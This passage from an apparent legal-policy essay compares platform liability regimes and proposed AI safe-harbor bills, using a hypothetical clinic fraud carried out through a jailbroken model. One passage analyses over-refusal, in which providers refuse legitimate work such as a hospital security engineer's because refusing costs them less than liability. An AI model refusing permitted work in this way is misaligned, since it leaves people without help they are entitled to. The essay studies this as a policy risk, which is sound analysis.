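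*Cox* concerns copyright, so it does not decide a negligence claim like the clinic's, but it could affect AI companies whose users infringe copyrights. In May a California judge refused to dismiss a claim that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading a collection of pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its software toolkit had many lawful uses. But the writers who sued had challenged only the scripts, which may have had no lawful use if their allegations are true (Frankfurt Kurnit (2026)).

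### The technical measures that nobody agreed on

When Congress wrote section 512, it expected copyright owners and internet companies to develop anti-piracy tools together, and it made accommodating those tools a condition of protection. But a tool counts only if both groups reach a broad consensus on it in an open, voluntary process. Internet companies that withheld their agreement therefore had no tools to accommodate and kept their protection. No tool qualified in nearly 25 years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The SMART Copyright Act, a 2022 bill, would have let the Librarian of Congress choose the tools by regulation, but it did not pass.

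### Content ID

The best-known tool was developed outside the statute. In October 2007, seven months after Viacom sued, YouTube introduced the system it now calls Content ID. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience, or leave it up and collect the advertising revenue.

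Google, which owns YouTube, said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID and had paid copyright owners more than $3 billion through it. Owners choose to collect the revenue in about 90 percent of claims. If YouTube kept its usual 45 percent share, it earned about $2.5 billion on the same videos. Its actual terms with owners are private, and some of the videos would have earned money anyway, but the system plainly made commercial sense. YouTube also needed licenses from studios and record labels, which would have been hard to get if it had ignored piracy.

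The lawsuit probably encouraged the investment too, though YouTube's victories showed that the law had not required it. In *Athos Overseas v. YouTube*, the courts rejected a film company's argument that YouTube's matching software gave it knowledge of copies that no notice had identified. Accepting that argument would have made a company that built a good detector worse off than one that built none.

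Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony*, observes that the safe harbors have shaped companies' and users' expectations more than liability rules have. Goldstein suggests that courts treat the practices that developed under the safe harbors as evidence of reasonable behavior. That would reward companies that follow those practices, but holding every host to YouTube's standard would require small sites to match a system that only a very large company could afford to build.

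### Europe's duty to make best efforts

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive moved away from relying on notices. Article 17 makes large platforms that share users' uploads directly liable for infringing uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to get a license and to keep out works that owners have identified to them. They must also remove material after a notice and try to prevent anyone from uploading it again. Courts judge these efforts by the industry's professional standards, taking into account the platform's size and the cost of suitable tools. Services less than three years old with annual revenue below €10 million have lighter duties.

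The best-efforts standard can rise without new legislation. When a matching tool becomes cheap, a platform that doesn't use it may no longer be making its best efforts, whereas an American host can ignore the tool and keep its protection. Because platforms are liable for what they let through, they may block too much. Article 17 therefore requires them to leave lawful uses such as quotation and parody available, and to let users complain to a human reviewer. The EU's highest court upheld the article in 2022 after a challenge by Poland, but ruled out filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Germany goes further and generally forbids platforms to automatically block a user's new work that includes less than 15 seconds of a film or song.

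Article 17's own effect on blocking is hard to measure because YouTube was already using Content ID in Europe and many governments applied the directive late. The clearest figures come from YouTube's worldwide report for the first half of 2021. Content ID made about 722 million claims, and uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or about 0.5 percent. Owners abandoned or lost 60 percent of the disputed claims, or about 2.2 million.

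About 0.3 percent of all claims were wrong if every undisputed claim was correct. The real figure is probably higher, because some users don't understand the dispute procedure or fear losing their accounts if they use it. Only a minority of the wrong claims block content, since most claims only divert the advertising revenue.

### What would be different for an AI provider

A statute modeled on section 512 would protect an AI provider that repaired the jailbreaks people reported and closed the accounts of users it knew to be criminals. The provider would probably respond as hosts did, by building an efficient department for handling reports and spending little on finding weaknesses itself. If an unrepaired jailbreak leads to four thefts, as in the earlier example, and is reported only after the first, even an immediate repair prevents at most three.

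Often no one would send a report. Copyright owners can search the internet for copies of their films, and many pay companies to do it, but the clinic cannot search the provider's conversations for plans to rob it. Although security researchers and the police would send some reports, a system that relies on outsiders to find the problem would work much worse for jailbreaks than it has for videos.

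A host can also limit the harm after an upload. If it removes a pirated film after a thousand people have watched it, the next ten thousand won't find it there. An AI provider can't take back a jailbroken answer by closing the fraudster's account, because he receives the answer as soon as the model writes it. Safeguards therefore have to prevent harm mainly before the answer arrives, which is harder than YouTube's task. YouTube's Content ID compares an upload with a reference copy, while a provider's filter has to judge whether someone who asks about a flaw in a clinic's server is a thief or the clinic's security consultant.

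Content ID is also weak evidence that AI providers would go far beyond a legal minimum. Matching a film to its owner created advertising revenue that YouTube and the owner could share, but an AI provider earns no comparable revenue by stopping a theft from a clinic.

A knowledge test like the one in *Viacom* would make account monitoring risky for an AI provider, because any suspicious pattern its staff noticed could later be used to prove that it knew about misuse. Standard technical measures illustrate a different risk, that a condition may never take effect if the companies that must meet it can decide whether it does. Fixed technical conditions would also go out of date quickly in AI. Anthropic's filters, for example, became far cheaper to run within a year.

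Over-refusal would be harder to correct than wrongful takedowns. A user whose video is taken down receives a notice and can demand it back, though few do. Someone whose question an AI model refuses usually has no procedure for contesting the refusal, and may not know whether it came from a filter, the model's training or a limit on what the model can do. If answering earns the provider two cents and exposes it to a possible $1 million judgment, refusing is more profitable whenever the chance of that judgment is above one in 50 million. A right to a quick human review would help a hospital's security engineer whose work the provider had blocked, but the patients who depend on that work would never know about the refusal, so they could not contest it.

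## What Section 230 immunity did to investment in safety

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, passed two years before the DMCA, gave internet companies much broader protection. It covers most non-copyright claims over what their users post and has almost no conditions. Section 230 therefore shows how companies behave when the law does not require them to be careful.

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a lawsuit against Prodigy, an early online service. In 1994 an anonymous user of a Prodigy bulletin board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for defamation. A New York judge ruled in 1995 that Prodigy was as responsible for the post as a publisher would be, because it screened messages and advertised that it did. A federal judge had earlier rejected a similar claim against CompuServe, a rival that did no screening, treating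 it like a bookstore, which is liable only if it has reason to know what a book contains. A service could therefore reduce its liability by moderating less.

The statute removed that penalty in two ways. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects good-faith decisions to remove material the service considers objectionable, and it also protects companies that supply filtering tools to others. Neither applies to federal crimes or intellectual property, which is why copyright has its own safe harbor.

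The leading interpretation of Section 230 is the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted ads on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but new ads kept appearing, and he was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that AOL should at least be liable for posts it knew about, as a bookstore would be.

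The court held that Section 230 protects a service even after it has been notified of an unlawful post. It reasoned that a company facing liability after every complaint would delete lawful posts, and would avoid screening because what it learned could make it liable. Hosts later did much the same under the DMCA. But the ruling also protects a company that reads a complaint and does nothing.

### Moderation without liability

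Many platforms spent heavily on moderation despite their immunity. Facebook said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. It had commercial reasons to do so, since advertisers do not want their products next to threats and pornography, and many users leave a site full of abuse. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) calls moderation a key tool for platforms "to survive and thrive."

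Business partners can apply pressure too. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the social network Parler refused to remove posts inciting violence. That month Apple and Google removed it from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler tightened its rules and returned. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compares posts from before and after the change and finds that the later posts used less toxic language and linked to more reliable news sites. Some of the improvement may have come from changes in who used the site.

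Commercial pressure has limits, however, because an owner can ignore advertisers he disagrees with or can afford to lose. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and loosened its rules, he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Australia's online safety regulator reported that the company, now called X, had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent.

Market pressure to invest in safety is weakest when the platform loses nothing if the victim leaves. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr that invited strangers to his home and workplace for sex. Herrick alleged that about 1,100 men responded and that Grindr sent only automatic replies to dozens of reports. Scruff, a competing app, removed the fake profiles and blocked the former boyfriend within a day. In 2019, the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of Herrick's suit against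 Grindr, mainly because of Section 230.

Both apps had the same immunity, so the law cannot explain why only Scruff acted. Scruff gained no legal advantage by acting, and Grindr was not held liable for failing to act. Herrick had stopped using Grindr, and its other users were not harmed when strangers came to his door. The clinic's patients would be in much the same position as Herrick if an AI provider ignored reports of a jailbreak.

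### What happened after Congress removed part of the immunity

Backpage, a classified advertising site, profited from harmful posts. By 2015 it had $135 million in annual revenue, mostly from advertisements for commercial sex. A Senate investigation found that, before publishing advertisements, the site deleted words suggesting that the person advertised was a child. A federal appeals court nevertheless held in 2016 that Section 230 barred trafficking victims from suing Backpage.

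Congress responded in 2018 with FOSTA, which removed the immunity for sites that knowingly assist, facilitate or support sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personals section two days after the Senate passed the bill, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The Justice Department seized Backpage two weeks later.

Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, measured the effect of losing both sites by testing whether conditions in 153 American cities changed more in those that had relied on the sites most heavily. They found no effect on prostitution arrests, reported trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Advertising recovered to nearly its old level within six months, and about three-quarters of the growth at the remaining sites was offshore, beyond the reach of American law.

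The result is strong evidence that users can move, but weak evidence about the effects of liability. The government seized Backpage before President Trump signed FOSTA, relying on a money-laundering indictment that did not depend on the new law. The study therefore measures what happens when two sites close, not whether fear of lawsuits made the surviving sites more careful.

A later draft paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, examines the market that remained, using prices from a site where customers review commercial sex services. After FOSTA, prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17 percent relative to others, which the researchers interpret as a fall in the number of trafficked minors. Several surviving sites had also added rules against advertising minors. But the review site did not allow reviewers to list anyone as under 18,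 so the researchers had to infer who was in the youngest group. Prices could also have risen because sellers charged more to compensate for greater legal risk.

The law also did harm. Hacking//Hustling's *Erased*, a study led by sex workers, surveyed 98 people who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street. The online workers reported that losing Backpage and other sites had damaged their income and safety. The samples were small and not random, so they cannot show how common the damage was. Craigslist also removed lawful personal advertisements, because it found closing the whole section cheaper than separating the harmful posts from the harmless ones. An AI provider that withdraws a useful ability makes a similar choice.

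Nearly all the commercial sex advertising moved to offshore sites, far more than the 40 percent at which Full safeguards stop being worth their extra cost in the earlier example. But moving to another AI model may be harder, because open-weight models still lag behind the best hosted ones, while the offshore sites offered almost the same service.

### Germany's fines for slow removal

Germany took a different approach with its Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, which took full effect in January 2018. Social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. Regulators could fine companies up to €50 million for systematic failures, so the incentive to comply did not depend on victims suing or proving a loss.

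Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared German towns with more and fewer far-right Facebook users before and after the law. They found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1 percent for each standard deviation of far-right Facebook use. Posts about refugees became less inflammatory, and people used the moderated platforms more, which suggests the rules did not simply drive users away. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two kinds of town would otherwise have followed similar trends.

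Early reports suggest that platforms did not remove everything people complained about. In the first half of 2018, Twitter removed about 11 percent of the posts reported under the law and YouTube about 27 percent. These figures don't measure how many removed posts were lawful, or how many posts users never wrote because they expected removal. Platforms could also avoid the duty by making complaints hard to file. Facebook made its NetzDG complaint form hard to find and recorded only 1,704 reported posts in the same period, compared with more than 200,000 at each of the other two companies. Germany fined it €2 million in 2019 for incomplete reporting.

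Germany's NetzDG is better evidence than FOSTA that a legal duty can improve safeguards without causing the service to close. But NetzDG relied on complaints, which come too late for most jailbreaks. A version of the DMCA for AI would have the same problem. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of NetzDG.

### Suing over the platform's own design

American plaintiffs have avoided the immunity by challenging a platform's design instead of its users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after three young men died in a high-speed crash. They alleged that a Snapchat filter, which displayed the user's speed on a photo, encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the claim concerned Snap's conduct as the maker of a product. Snap removed the filter the next month, before any court had decided whether it was defective.

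In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. Other appeals courts, including the Fourth Circuit in 2025, have protected recommendation algorithms, so companies are uncertain which design decisions could lead to liability.

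The first trials over addictive design produced large judgments in 2026. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury awarded a woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube, and that the total against Meta in a New Mexico case had reached almost $950 million. On August 10 the Ninth Circuit refused to decide before trial whether Section 230 bars about 2,400 similar federal suits. Meta and YouTube have appealed the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta argues that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform.

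The Ninth Circuit's refusal matters because much of the value of immunity comes from avoiding the expense of a trial. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services without Meta's resources will have to pay to defend suits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and will delete more of their users' speech to avoid being sued. Careful and careless services both bear that cost, so it does little to reward better safeguards.

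*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed on August 26 to pay 47 states and add daily time limits for children, age checks and stronger parental controls. Later reports put the amount at $18 billion. Years of bad publicity had not led to these terms, but Meta accepted them after a week of trial. The settlement does not prove what caused the changes, but a company is unlikely to accept such terms unless it fears losing.

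These cases involved harm to users. People harmed by a user did worse in New York, where survivors of a 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket and relatives of the ten people killed sued companies whose platforms had allegedly radicalized the gunman. On November 23, 2026, the state's highest court dismissed the suits by four votes to three. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that Section 230 defeated the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan. It did not defeat the claims against Meta, YouTube and Reddit, which failed because the court found the shooting too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of the platforms' design.

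The clinic's patients could argue that their case differs from the Buffalo case, because they would claim only that the provider's model helped a thief carry out an ordinary kind of fraud, not that it turned an ordinary person into a thief. But losing its immunity would not by itself make the provider liable.

### Whether the immunity covers what a model writes

Section 230 protects a service only from claims over information that "another information content provider" supplied. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a content provider, so a company and its user can both be providers of the same information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a company loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, a housing site, lost immunity for requiring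 users to answer discriminatory questions but kept it for comments that users wrote freely.

The case for applying Section 230 to AI output is that users choose what to ask and that models learn from text other people wrote. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that the protections extend to generative AI platforms. Supporters can also point to rulings that protect search engines when they display short extracts from web pages.

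The opposing argument is stronger for most answers, because a model composes new sentences rather than copying published ones as a search engine does. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* observes that people also learn from others' words and are still responsible for the sentences they write. It adds that subsection (c)(2) assumes a company is moderating someone else's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not protect chatbots' output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 oral argument, but neither his remark nor Wyden and Cox's later views bind a court.

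Whether Section 230 protects an AI provider may depend on what the user supplied. If the clinic's fraudster wrote a false invoice and asked the model only to correct its spelling, he supplied everything that made it unlawful. If the model planned the intrusion, or generated the images as Grok did, the provider's product contributed the harmful part.

Few courts have had to decide whether Section 230 covers AI output. Tran points out that OpenAI did not invoke it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit that the company won on other grounds, and suggests that AI companies avoid the argument because a court might rule that AI output is not speech. Tran also writes that nobody has materially raised Section 230 in a case over AI-generated text, but a federal court in California considered it a month before Tran's paper, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors had lost money in an alleged fraud and blamed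 advertisements on Meta's platforms. The court rejected the defense because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the ads.

The court later dismissed the investors' case anyway, because federal securities law overrode their claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). In a companion case, the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithm spread the advertisements, and the court accepted the Section 230 defense.

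Congress could settle the question. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Hawley's earlier bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity failed after Senator Cruz objected. Two proposals from December 2025 would change Section 230 more broadly. A bill from Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin would repeal it two years after the bill became law, and the Deepfake Liability Act in the House would make protection depend on taking reasonable steps against cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes.

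Excluding AI from Section 230 would spare victims an early legal fight. The White House framework could have a larger effect because, read broadly, it would protect providers even if courts decide that Section 230 does not.

### What reputation can replace

Under unconditional immunity, a company invests in safety only as far as the investment pays commercially. In the earlier example, suppose that every dollar of misuse harm costs the provider some fraction of a dollar in lost business. That fraction affects how much the provider spends on safety in the same way as the enforcement rate under strict liability, and the two add together. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

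| Provider's share of the harm | None | Basic | Full | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, through lost business | 10 | 14 | 26.5 | None |
| 30 percent, through lost business | 30 | 22 | 29.5 | Basic |
| 70 percent, with strict liability added | 70 | 38 | 35.5 | Full |

In the last row, the provider loses business worth 30 percent of the harm and pays damages for another 40 percent. Under strict liability alone, it would choose Full only if the enforcement rate were above 60 percent, but with this much lost business, a rate above 30 percent is enough. Reputation can therefore make a weak liability rule work, although reputation alone does not produce the best result in this example.

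The share is probably high for a scandal that frightens business customers, such as a model that leaks their data, and close to zero for thefts like the clinic's. A provider motivated only by its reputation would tend to spend on preventing the harms its customers can see.

Reputation also depends partly on the lawsuits that immunity prevents. Leaked documents started the investigation that led to Meta's settlement, but the public cannot count on employees to leak, and when a judge dismisses a suit at the start, the company's internal records usually stay private. If Grindr had had to explain in court why it left Herrick's reports unanswered, its users and advertisers would have learned how it handled complaints, and some might have preferred Scruff.

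## Writing a safe harbor for AI providers

Section 230 protects platforms almost unconditionally. A legislature can ask AI providers for more in return for protection, and drafters have already proposed several ways to do so. OpenAI supported one of them, the Illinois General Assembly's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in 2025. California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 to protect developers whose models a private body had certified. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes a similar scheme.

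The table gives their main terms. For SB 813, it uses the March 2025 version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). All four offer immunity from civil claims.

| Text | Claims covered | What the developer must do | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Disasters with 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Publish a safety protocol and a report on the model | Causing the harm recklessly or on purpose |
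| RISE Act | Errors made when a professional uses AI to serve a client | Publish technical documents and known limitations | Recklessness, willful misconduct, some late updates |
| SB 813 | Harm from a certified model | Get certified | Losing the certificate |
| Ball's plan | Tort claims over users' misuse | Pass a yearly private audit | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, losing the certificate |

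### Why a legislature might agree

Ball's strongest argument is that a safe harbor would give providers certainty. Without a statute, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI will write the first standards, in whatever order lawsuits arrive. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Unpredictable verdicts can also make a provider spend too much or too little on safeguards, as Craswell and Calfee showed. With a published standard, the provider knows in advance what it has to build, and people who understand filters can write the standard.

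A safe harbor can also draw in providers that would otherwise do very little to resist misuse. Ball thinks certification would help them sell to business customers, especially in regulated industries. If so, part of the reward for joining would come from extra sales rather than from victims' lost legal claims.

The Trump administration has publicly rejected the idea. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged a House committee not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability" (FedScoop, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He told CNBC much the same the following week (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In early October he told Axios that the companies must own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

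Bessent was only partly right that the companies were asking for an exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay calling for slower AI development. FedScoop notes that in it he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." That probably refers to antitrust law, which Ball says can make it risky for competitors to share safety information. Such a waiver would not affect the clinic's patients. But that spring OpenAI had supported SB 3444, which would have taken claims away from victims.

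### Which claims to cover

SB 3444 would not affect the patients' claims, because their losses are far below $1 billion. It would remove liability for disasters of roughly the size at which the ARCH Act would make liability strict, but only if somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if the model acts with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

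A criminal who jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step through an attack on a power grid fits neither description, so the provider would not be protected. If he gave the model a goal and left it to work alone, the provider might be protected. This is strange because the provider's monitoring matters most when no person is supervising the model.

The RISE Act covers mistakes, such as a doctor relying on an AI system that misreads a scan, but not misuse. According to the bill's findings, professionals have a duty to understand the tools they use and need clear information to do so. Disclosure works in that setting because the person who reads about a weakness can avoid it. It does not work in the clinic case, because the patients would never see the documents and the fraudster might find the list of weaknesses useful.

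Only Ball's plan directly targets cases like the clinic's, since it names fraud and cyberattacks among the harms it is meant to prevent. If the provider had a certificate, the patients and the clinic would have a tort claim against it only if they could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. Nobody can sue the phone company over a swindler's call, and Ball argues that no company could afford to pay for everything people do with intelligence.

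The comparison to a phone company is weaker for a hosted model, because a phone company only carries the swindler's words, while a model writes the plan and can refuse. Ball also points out that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays victims from a fund, and Ball's plan has no fund, so victims would bear the whole loss. A drafter who likes the rest of the plan could fix this by requiring certified providers to contribute to one.

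### Publishing documents

The easiest safe harbor condition to write is a requirement to publish something. SB 3444 calls for a safety protocol with a high-level summary of seven subjects, including testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity. The developer chooses its own thresholds and may redact trade secrets and security details. It must state "whether and how" it will use outside evaluators, so a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

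A bigger problem is that the developer must follow its protocol before releasing the model, but the bill attaches no condition to what it does afterward. A provider that ignored three reports of a jailbreak would keep its immunity unless a court found it reckless. A new model needs no documents if the developer foresees no material difference in risk from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer can also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models, even if the models do poorly.

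OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill and warned against a patchwork of state rules, according to PPC Land (2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic instead backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Weil told Munis that the OpenAI-backed approach was "pretty indefensible."

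SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. Its sponsor, Bill Cunningham, conceded in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. After extending the committee deadline several times, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). It requires large developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors or face fines, but does not offer them immunity in exchange.

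### Following recognized practices

Ohio set a stricter condition in 2018. Its Data Protection Act gives a business an affirmative defense against data breach lawsuits that allege poor security. The business must prove that it had and followed a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements vary with the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools.

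Other states have copied the idea, often with weaker protection. Utah adopted a similar defense in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects businesses only from punitive damages, and a 2025 Texas law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's legislature passed a broad immunity in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, objecting that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

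State laws that give companies a safe harbor in data breach suits, such as Ohio's, are poor evidence that safe harbors improve security. Nobody has shown convincingly that Ohio's law reduced breaches. Most breach suits settle, so courts have had few chances to decide what counts as reasonable conformity, and companies have been slow to gain the certainty the laws were meant to provide. A company with customers in forty states also gains little from protection in one. The laws do show that a legislature can refer to an outside framework instead of writing its own, but experts had spent years developing those frameworks, and nothing as settled exists for jailbreak resistance.

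### Installing something that works

The American card networks tied liability to a specific technology, and the effects are much easier to see. Until October 2015, when a criminal used a copy of a card's magnetic stripe in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually took the loss. From that month, Visa, Mastercard and the other large networks moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted chip cards. The shop paid if it swiped a chip card on an old terminal, while the bank paid if it had not issued a chip card or if both sides had upgraded.

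Shops responded by starting to accept chip cards. Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted them in September 2015 and about 3.7 million by mid-2019. At merchants that had upgraded, losses from counterfeit cards were 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

Much of the fraud moved elsewhere, however. The table shows the Federal Reserve's estimates of card fraud in billions of dollars.

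| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 3.68 | 2.91 | −0.77 |
| Remote, mostly online | 3.40 | 4.57 | +1.17 |
| Total | 7.08 | 7.48 | +0.40 |

Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because online sales grew by about 15 percent in 2016. At that rate, remote fraud would have reached about $3.91 billion. The remaining $0.66 billion equals about 85 percent of the fall in in-person fraud. This is a crude estimate for a single year, and criminals may have had other reasons to go online, such as a larger supply of stolen card numbers. But 85 percent is far above the 40 percent threshold for displaced harm in the earlier example. A drafter should expect a condition that covers only one route to push some criminals onto another, so the conditions for an AI safe harbor should cover filters, accounts and resold access together.

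The chip rule had two advantages that an AI safe harbor would lack. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copied card nearly useless, and it has kept working for years. No AI safeguard has stayed effective for that long. The rule also left the loss with a bank or a shop in every case, and either could act against fraud, while an AI safe harbor would leave the loss with the clinic's patients, who could do nothing about the misuse.

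### Who certifies, and who pays

Under Ohio's law, a business has to prove its compliance in court after a breach, with experts on both sides, which removes much of the certainty that justifies a safe harbor. SB 813 and Ball's plan would instead have a private body check the developer in advance. Sen. McNerney's office said that the standards would be public and voluntary, and that a developer could lose its certificate by failing to meet them.

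If developers choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient. Under Ball's proposal, several licensed certifiers would compete, and a public commission could revoke their licenses. If a certifier lost its license, every developer that relied on it would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

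A commission's threat to cancel a certifier's license may not be credible. If one certifier approved the three largest providers, canceling its license would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, and a commission might tolerate a lot of lax certification to avoid that. A commission that could suspend one certificate at a time, or fine the certifier, would be more likely to act.

Illinois's SB 315 has useful rules on auditor independence. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other, and a developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. The auditor checks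 whether the developer complied with the law, which is not the same as checking whether its safeguards stop criminals.

An experiment in India suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. For a random group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers could not tell which change mattered most, but someone drafting a safe harbor can copy all of the changes. Once SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers fees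 to cover the cost of administering it, and a similar fee could pay for testing.

A safe harbor that depends on certification also needs enough certifiers. In 2016 merchants sued the card networks, alleging that they had bought chip terminals but could not get them certified in time to avoid the new liability. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified AI auditors at first. A statute could protect a provider while it waits for a test it applied for on time, as long as the provider did not cause the delay.

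California has chosen to increase the supply of certifiers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that laws signed in September created a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems. A provider could offer such an assessment as evidence of reasonable care even if it gave no automatic protection from liability.

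### How much protection to give

Immunity is the strongest protection a legislature can offer, and descriptions of SB 813 from different times also mention two weaker ones. The Senate committee called the protection immunity, the law firm Pillsbury described an affirmative defense, and BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarized a version with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A provider using an affirmative defense has to prove that it qualifies, while under a rebuttable presumption victims can still win by showing that the provider was careless despite its certificate.

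Ball would accept a presumption, though he expects some companies to stay out if the safe harbor offers nothing more. He also suggests limiting full protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. The clinic's patients would still lose their claims under that version, but providers would remain liable for the largest disasters, where their mistakes do the most harm.

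None of these versions gives a provider much reason to do better than the standard requires. Reducing damages without removing them can help. In the earlier example, Full safeguards cost $25 million a year and leave $15 million of harm, while adding the New safeguard raises the cost to $30 million and leaves only $2 million. Suppose that Full is enough for a certificate, that the provider is strictly liable without one, and that the enforcement rate is 0.8. With immunity, the provider stops at Full. If a certified provider still owed half the damages, the totals would be:

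- Full: 25 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 15 = $31 million;
- New: 30 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = $30.8 million.

The provider would choose New by a small margin, and would do so whenever a certified provider owed more than about 48 percent of the damages.

The same reduction in damages helps when enforcement is weaker. At an enforcement rate of 0.5, a strictly liable provider without a certificate chooses Basic, at a total cost of $30 million. With a certificate and half damages, Full costs it 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 = $28.75 million, so it joins and improves its safeguards, provided that certification costs less than $1.25 million a year. It would not go further and adopt New. Full immunity would give the provider a stronger reason to join, but no financial reason to prevent the remaining harm.

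### When protection ends

Under most of the texts, a developer loses protection if it was reckless, but recklessness is hard to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar "very low" for developers. The bill may set it lower than its sponsor intended. A developer that takes the European or federal route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)," which contains both the rule against recklessness and the duty to publish. A reckless developer could argue that signing an agreement with an agency satisfied both. A court would probably reject the argument, but the drafter could have prevented it by limiting the clause to the publishing duties.

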